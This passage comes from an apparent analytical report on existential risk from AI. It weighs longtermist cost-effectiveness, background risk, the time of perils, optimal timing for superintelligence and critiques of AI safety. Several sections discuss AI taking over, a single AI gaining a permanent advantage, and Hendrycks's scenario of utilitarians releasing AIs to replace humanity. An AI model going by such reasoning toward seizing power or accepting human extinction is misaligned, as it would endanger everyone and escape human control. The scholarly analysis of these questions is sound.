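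The model gives every century the same value, which may seem unfair to longtermists because later centuries might hold many more people, so Thorstad also considers cases where value grows. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half a present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the benefit is 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2%, the same two assumptions give 50 centuries and about 50,000. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for optimists than for pessimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to survive long enough to benefit from it.

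Making later centuries safer as well doesn't help much either. With a 20% risk, a 10% relative cut in *every* future century is worth only five ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to reductions of varying duration and to more complicated patterns of risk.

### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. He argues that longtermists confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one century, ignore background risk, and assume that the population will be as large as the available resources allow.

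His example of confusing the two kinds of risk is Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom's total of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to last a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity must face an average risk below about two in a million per century. Achieving even this tiny-sounding reduction therefore requires later generations to be extraordinarily safe, and we have little control over that.

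In a comment on a forum copy of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agrees with the arithmetic but denies that Bostrom made a mistake. He argues that Bostrom needs only some chance, perhaps one in a million, that those safe centuries will come even if the spending does nothing to bring them about. Ord thinks the chance is much higher, and points out that the nautilus has existed for some 500 million years.

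Thorstad's main example of an estimate that ignores background risk is from 2017, when Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biology. They assumed that extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting a million years. If the total risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth only 5 × 10¹² years of life, so each year of life saved costs 2,000 times as much as they estimated. Thorstad reworked all three of their estimates.

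| Extinction risk from biology, per century | Original cost per year of life | Cost if total risk is 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Good global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. By that standard, the programme looked excellent under most of the original figures, but it fails under all of the revised ones. If the total risk is 1%, it meets the standard only under the highest estimate of the biological risk.

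These numbers show how much background risk can matter, but they don't transfer directly to AI, where Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion is enough to remove the same share of the risk. Ord also defends the million-year figure, on the grounds that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would make the expected future longer than that. He thinks the assumption that the risk will stay high is more contentious. A reader asked him why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

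The complaint about population doesn't depend on any future catastrophe. The average number of children per woman fell from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022, and is already below two in most rich countries. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, and that even at 1.8 the total is about 30 billion.

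Adding the people now alive gives 28 to 38 billion lives. This is a little above the 25 billion at which AI safety does as much good as bed nets, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures for risk and spending. If those demographic projections hold, a donor who cares about all future generations should value the two about equally, even if nothing else ever threatens humanity.

Small groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both. Birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and they kept falling in rich countries despite washing machines and disposable nappies. But projecting the decline over thousands of years requires the strong assumption that no later society will find a way to raise its birth rate. Ord doubts that extending current trends for millions of years is better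 than asking how many people the Earth could support. He thinks including the possibility of permanent decline would not change the expected total much. He is right if a large population is at all likely, since a 10% chance of 10¹⁴ lives still adds 10¹³ lives to the expected total.

Ord also objects to the word "mistakes", since the dispute is about assumptions, not anyone's mathematics. But he agrees that high risk in every century makes reducing the risk in a single century less valuable, and says he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

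### If the danger passes

Longtermists can believe that existential risk is high now and still expect a long future if they accept the time of perils hypothesis, which says that this high risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. He imagined that civilisations on many worlds gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control it while others perish.

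Thorstad shows that both the length of the dangerous period and the risk after it matter. Humanity has to survive the rest of the dangerous period before it can benefit from the safe one. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one more dangerous century, but only a 13% chance of surviving nine.

This table applies his formula to the same $100 donation for AI safety. The arithmetic is again this report's own, and it assumes a total risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

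| How long the danger lasts | Lives saved if later risk is 1% | If later risk is 0.1% | If later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 centuries | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 10 centuries | 0.18 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 20 centuries | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 50 centuries | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The full longtermist benefit returns if the danger ends with this century, but a danger that lasts fifty centuries has about the same effect as one that lasts forever. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for only a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive. Someone who faces it every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

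It is harder to explain why the risk should fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. He considers the case where countries become united enough to care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. A country with 5% of the world's people would then count at most twenty times as much benefit from reducing existential risk, and China and India, which each have more than 15%, would count less than seven times as much. He thinks that would be a real improvement but far too small to explain the fall in risk.

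The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that wealth will bring safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should move more workers and research into safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger. The dangers of AI and engineered diseases come from technology, which safety research also produces. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also aim them at it. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, though each country would prefer to let others pay.

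Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" could stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, because even a hostile AI couldn't reach them faster than light, but nobody will build them for many centuries.

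Even if the risk falls, later generations have to keep it low. If this century's risk is one in ten, humanity would need about 100,000 centuries with no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Thorstad sees this as a coordination problem between generations, since each one makes sacrifices for safety that mostly benefits people born later, and none can punish its successors for being careless. Ord thinks this is a very good point. He has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to staying within a share of a limited total risk.

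### Could AI end the danger?

AI might reduce risk greatly and permanently, which wisdom, wealth and space settlement seem unlikely to do. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI systems with good goals could block threats from ones with bad goals. He also argues that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, because advanced technology would let a civilisation keep the same policies indefinitely.

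*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, adds that AI may be a different kind of danger from nuclear war. Countries that keep nuclear weapons run some risk of war every year, but people who survive the move to AI far more capable than they are may not have to face that danger again. If so, it is a mistake to include the AI risk in every later century. A single benign AI that gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors might also suppress the other risks.

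This would make AI safety much more valuable than most other work on existential risk. A vaccine programme may help humanity survive until the danger passes, but successful work on AI could end the danger. Nuclear war or engineered diseases could still kill everyone before such an AI is built, so how long that takes matters too.

Thorstad leaves this argument out of *High risk, low reward* because, he says, the questions about AI are too difficult to settle in one paper. Elsewhere he is sceptical of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that work notes that doubting the hypothesis might also make people less worried about existential risk from AI. Scepticism about the hypothesis therefore weakens the case for expecting AI to police the world for a billion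 years, as well as the case for expecting it to destroy humanity.

An AI powerful enough to provide lasting safety could also make permanent the kind of dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe, so that safety is valuable only if the system in charge is good. People would also have to give the AI this power before they could see how the AI would use it over centuries. Some safety research could reduce this danger, but making an AI obedient is not enough if the person it obeys wants to be a dictator.

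In a comment on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reader points out that this changes the longtermist argument. The original argument was that dangerous technology could prevent a huge number of good lives. The new one also requires that the same technology, used well, could remove nearly all other risks. The reader thinks many people, including funders, would find this much less attractive, and that anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligent AI will reject it. That seems right, although people who already think AI could kill everyone can hardly dismiss the idea that it could also be powerful enough to protect them.

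### Not knowing the risk

Nobody knows whether the time of perils hypothesis is true, but a small chance that it is can make a large difference. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever. They give a 1% chance to a safe future with 10¹⁴ lives. That possibility alone is worth

$$10^{-12} \times 0.01 \times 10^{14} = 1 \text{ life per } \$100$$

This is 20 times the 0.05 lives they would save if they were certain of the 20% risk, and 40 times what nets would save.

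When the level of risk is uncertain, the expected length of the future is found by working out the length for each possible risk and then averaging those lengths. Suppose someone thinks that a risk of 20% per century and a risk of 0.1% are equally likely. The future would last about five centuries in the first case and a thousand in the second, so its expected length is about 500 centuries, almost all of which comes from the lower risk. Averaging the risks first would give about 10% per century, which wrongly suggests a future of ten centuries.

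*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point about the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds reasonable, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The second figure is too low for anyone who is unsure of the annual risk, because thousands of years without extinction would be good evidence that the true risk was lower. In the example of the donor, people living after 20 centuries without extinction should raise their estimate of the chance that the future is safe from 1% to nearly 50%.

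The 1% is a guess. The post's writer considers 5% or 10% reasonable for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the writer answered that it was just a subjective judgement. The exact figure hardly matters to a donor comparing AI safety with nets. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, a 1 in 4,000 chance of the safe future is enough for AI safety to match nets, even if the donor ignores all the other people who would be saved.

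The chance of a safe future matters much more if the money achieves less. If $1 billion removes only 0.001% of the risk, the donor needs a 25% chance of the safe future to break even. Many people could reasonably think the chance is lower than that, though few could confidently put it below 1%. Thorstad also notes that different kinds of objection are stronger in combination. A donor who divides the expected benefit by 100 for background risk, by 10 for population decline and by 10 for doubts about population ethics has divided it by 10,000 in total, which is more than the whole advantage that 10¹⁴ lives gave AI safety over nets.

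*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts reductions like these but starts from a much larger future. It supposes that there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would get that far after avoiding one catastrophe. Together these make preventing the catastrophe a hundred times less valuable, which the paper argues is negligible compared with Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. That is true, but so would a factor of a trillion be. A donor who relies on this argument is no longer using the estimate of background risk, and needs to be comfortable with tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Ord himself suggests that the reliance on tiny probabilities would be a better target for critics than the estimates of how long humanity will last.

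### Tarsney's two models

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines this dependence on tiny probabilities in more detail. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a global health programme that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. The other makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

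He chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that the same sum lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times as much. However, later dangers could undo some of that benefit within the thousand years.

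The benefit ends when some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died out earlier. Tarsney calls the yearly chance of such an event *r*. In his steady state model, people never leave the solar system, and human life continues to produce six billion years of healthy life each year, for up to 500 million years. Ignoring that limit, the longtermist option is better if

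$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-14} \times 6 \times 10^9}{r} > 10{,}000$$

This requires *r* to be below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, or roughly 1 in 800,000 per century. The formula has the same form as Thorstad's *v*/*r*. Tarsney regards the condition as very demanding, but it depends heavily on his figure for how much the money raises the chance of survival. If $1 million raised it by 10⁻⁸, an *r* of 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century, would be low enough.

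In the cubic growth model, people start to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of the time that has passed, so later years are far more valuable than earlier ones. The longtermist option is better if the risk, *r*, is below 0.0135% per year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on until their new planet became crowded. If each planet took a thousand years to become crowded, the risk would have to be below about 0.15% per century.

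Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the models. He assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to space being settled and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million per year. Even so, the longtermist option comes out about 47 times as good as the health programme. He also considers a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build enormous computers around the stars, each running 10²⁵ happy lives at a time. With that included, the longtermist option comes out more than 100 billion times as good.

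Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds despite the difficulty of predicting the far future if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views, this result depends on a combination of assumptions with a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he is uneasy about relying on such a small probability. On more optimistic views about space settlement and what the spending achieves, that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or higher.

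A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets can avoid the most extreme of these gambles by leaving space settlement out of the calculation. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and humanity then has a 1% chance of being safe on Earth for a million years, the money has a 1 in 10 million chance of securing that future.

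## Weighing safety against the cost of delay

AI safety measures cost money, and some, such as months of testing before a release or a ban on training larger models, also postpone whatever good advanced AI would do. Two people who agree about the risk can still disagree enormously about how long a delay is worth accepting, because ten years is trivial in the history of a species but a large part of the time a seventy-year-old has left.

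*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If computers built around the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

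Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed, even though every second of delay loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, removing one percentage point of existential risk is worth 1% of that time. This is the basis for his best-known figure, that a one-point reduction justifies a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the benefit of lower risk.

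He already saw in 2003 that people who count only those now alive would reason differently. If none of those people would live to see humans settle the stars, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, a disaster he considered similar in scale to poverty and disease. But new technology might keep some of them alive long enough to benefit. They would then want it to arrive before they died, and would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

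### Counting only people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) weighs the safety gained by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, against the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and about 170,000 people now die every day. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

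His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

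$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

If success adds only 20 years, people get 60 years instead of 1,400, and the threshold for acceptable risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would rise to 67%.

The 97% threshold assumes that people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year, and many don't. If they discount later years by 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the same calculation gives a threshold of 44%. He also considers people who would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. If the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, based on an estimate from health economics, the threshold falls only slightly, to 93%.

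Even 44% is far above most experts' estimates of the risk. But a choice between launching now and never launching leaves out what most supporters of AI safety want, which is to launch later, when it is safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model includes this option. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the present rate, which is 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. If *P* is the risk of catastrophe at the moment, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

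$$\text{yearly fall in risk} > 0.025\,(1-P) - 0.0007$$

A person who dies while waiting loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the 2.5% shrinks as the risk grows. The 0.0007 allows for the ordinary year of life that people enjoy while they wait. At a risk of 20%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's 2003 utilitarian argument required a reduction of only one in a billion, so counting only people alive now makes the required reduction about 20 million times as large.

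This table gives the best delay in years, calculated from his formula without discounting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 |
| 5% | None | None | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | None | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

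In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. When waiting is worthwhile at all, the level of risk at which it is best to launch depends only on the rate of progress. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it began at 50% or 80%. If research halves the risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%.

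If the initial risk is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes more than about 37% of the remaining risk each year. Discounting the future can lengthen the best delay. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount rate raises it from eight months to over two and a half years. But if life after a successful launch is much better than life now, discounting can shorten the best delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

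Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of some months or a few years once the system exists. In several, it is even worth building the system faster so that researchers reach the productive period sooner.

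He also adds safety tests, which a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe would fail 20% of the time. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but a system that keeps failing is probably very dangerous. The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results, rather than a fixed date. Such a rule only helps if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

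In the model, present people have a reason to avoid long waits, but also a strong reason to fund safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% a year, launching at the best time gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years. If better research makes it fall by 50% a year, they can launch sooner and more safely, and their life expectancy rises to about 1,230 years. Research that causes no delay also becomes more valuable when success means a very long life. Removing one percentage point of risk at launch adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy if survivors would live for 1,400 years, compared with about five months if they would live for 40. The comparison with bed nets changes much less, because a child saved from malaria might also live to benefit from superintelligence.

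Bostrom warns that none of this supports a particular policy by itself. Nobody can set the launch date at will. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. It might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the ban ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company pausing for as long as its lead lasts, since the pause would end when a rival caught up, but he thinks such leads last only a few months. He says much less about how a pause might help, though he mentions that calls for one could increase funding for safety research.

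His assumption about medicine also matters. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years for a safer launch then carries a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Someone who wants both long life and safety therefore has a reason to support research on ageing.

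### What growth and longer lives are worth

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking for this benefit. In his model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately.

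The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure by γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are, but if γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones scales wellbeing so that a year of life is worth six times the average American's annual consumption, in line with the usual value of a statistical life. With γ at 2, that American's wellbeing is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth for which few people would take a large risk of death.

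The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction in his model.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's model, a person cares only about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. The limits in the last column are still well below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because AI doubles life expectancy in Jones's model but multiplies people's remaining years by 35 in Bostrom's.

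Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much stricter limits. If AI raises growth to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, they calculate that the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2. Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since their table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.

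Their results differ from Jones's largely because of how they measure wellbeing. They set it at zero when people consume only enough to subsist, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value raises their limits on acceptable risk to about 16% for a γ of 1.5 and 8% for a γ of 2. Their finding that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life. They also leave out the possibility that AI will help people live longer, which made the largest difference to Jones's results when γ was 2 or 3.

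The people who decide may not share most people's caution. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies might make the choice for everyone, and their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. If an entrepreneur has a risk aversion (γ) of 1 and everyone else has a γ of 2, the entrepreneur would accept a 35% risk for faster growth, while the others would accept only about 5%.

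Jones's model also offers a choice between using AI now and never using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of using AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the pause was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. People with a low γ would keep using the AI for decades, so they would benefit from the lower risk for much longer. Houlden advises against taking the exact figures too seriously.

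### Whose risk is it to take?

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent, although superintelligence would put everyone at risk. He thinks at least a solid majority of people should agree, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He expects that most people wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but this seems a fair guess, and overriding people's wishes to increase their life expectancy would be an extreme form of paternalism.

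Even if everyone wanted to live as long as possible, they would disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

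Bostrom considers the opposite view, that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. This would favour the young, who haven't yet had their 70 years, and would therefore support a later launch. He rejects this view. He thinks people associate great age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

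Bostrom's argument about the worst off depends on them sharing in the benefits. If a poor person has a 10% chance of receiving the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, and otherwise lives for another 40, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the highest risk worth taking falls to 25%. Bostrom notes that the citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of the paper.

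The calculation also assumes that failure is no worse than death. Critics have objected that a badly designed AI, or a dictator with an obedient one, might keep people alive in permanent servitude. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Jones acknowledges that in his model a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would disagree. If, for either reason, failure is as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the threshold falls from 97% to 49%.

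Bostrom agrees that people care about more than their own survival, but he replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, and his model omits it, although he had cited it as a reason to reduce existential risk.

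Häggström's angriest charge is that setting future generations aside lets Bostrom recommend recklessness and later deny that he meant it. Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't defend this restriction as the correct moral view. He regards concern for existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it worth studying separately, as he did with the opposite view in 2003. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The charge of evasion seems unfair, since the paper states its restriction at the start. But Häggström is right to worry that a politician might quote the 97% without that restriction, which would badly mislead people.

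MacAskill warns that concern for their own generation could lead people to push for faster AI. The warning applies even to people who take the danger seriously. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks research reduces it by a tenth each year, could support a large budget for safety research and still oppose any pause longer than eight months.

### When valuing the future doesn't favour caution

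Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, however, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer and the population would grow faster. This result depends on the assumption that AI must be used now or never. A longtermist who could wait a century for a safer system would still get nearly all the benefits. Jones says it may be best to delay while there is still a way to lower the risk.

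Longtermists might accept a high risk to humans for another reason. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a future full of happy AIs. These utilitarians want the largest total wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems can be conscious, and can get more happiness than people from the same amount of energy, giving them almost all resources would produce the largest total. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Under that split, if wellbeing were proportional to resources, human extinction would reduce total wellbeing by only about 0.01%.

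The term "existential risk" can hide this possibility. In 2003 Bostrom defined it as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI, so minimising existential risk doesn't necessarily mean protecting humans. If happy AIs replaced humanity and settled the galaxy, every human would be gone, but by that definition it might not be an existential catastrophe.

Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who think this would waste most of the future's potential might then release AIs capable of taking over. He has little evidence that anyone would do this. He lists marriages, shared houses and jobs that connect leading AI companies with effective altruism, and quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be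 morally superior. He accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

Commenters on the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* also disputed Hendrycks's reasoning. One pointed out that utilitarians may doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they will suffer, and so prefer humans to stay in control. The same commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and said that slave owners would have disliked them too. Another argued that even someone who wants AIs to inherit the future must first work out how to give them the right goals, since an AI with arbitrary goals wouldn't aim at anyone's wellbeing.

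Utilitarians who hope for a future of happy AIs therefore have no reason to hurry. Spending a thousand years getting the AIs' goals right would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. They might be far more willing to delay the launch than someone who counts only people alive now, and far less concerned about whether any humans survive it.

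## Asking whom the argument serves

Critics of AI safety often ask who gains when people believe its warnings. They make four charges: that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products, that it invites rules that shut out competitors, that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that longtermism lets a wealthy few set priorities for everyone. Only the last charge is about longtermism, and the other three would apply equally to someone who argued for AI safety by considering only people alive now.

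### Extinction as an advertisement

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where such warnings come from. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things nobody else can understand, and that the danger makes them look brilliant because it seems to follow from their genius. He adds that they now seem to believe the myth themselves.

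If he is right, a company that tells investors its product might end the world may also be boasting that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

The main reply is that nobody has shown this effect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. They also point out that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to advertise danger. This last point is weaker than it looks, since a company might welcome vague talk about future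 superintelligence and still want to hide a specific failure in a recent test.

Ball's own history also counts against the idea that the industry invented the story. He dates a prominent version of it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. People who were already worried about AI later helped to found both companies. They may well have found the story useful afterwards, but that is different from inventing it.

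Ball thinks the right response is to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. That may help a journalist, but a donor still needs to know how likely a catastrophe is. A warning can also be true even if it serves as an advertisement. A drug company that warns about overdoses is also telling people that its drug is strong, but people do die of overdoses.

### Rules that suit the companies

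In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023) report in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". She thought the signatories wanted to build institutions that would protect their own position, and to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

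Critics give two accounts of what companies want from such statements. In one, companies want strict rules, because a rich company can afford expensive tests and a small rival can't. In the other, they want weak rules or none, and talk about future dangers so that lawmakers will trust them to regulate themselves. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are closer to the second. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, about her joint paper with Torres, accuses the movement to build human-level AI of using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

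A critic can attribute a company's support for any law to self-interest. If the law is strict, the critic can say it shuts out rivals, and if it is weak, that it protects the company from scrutiny. It is more useful to look at what the company has asked for.

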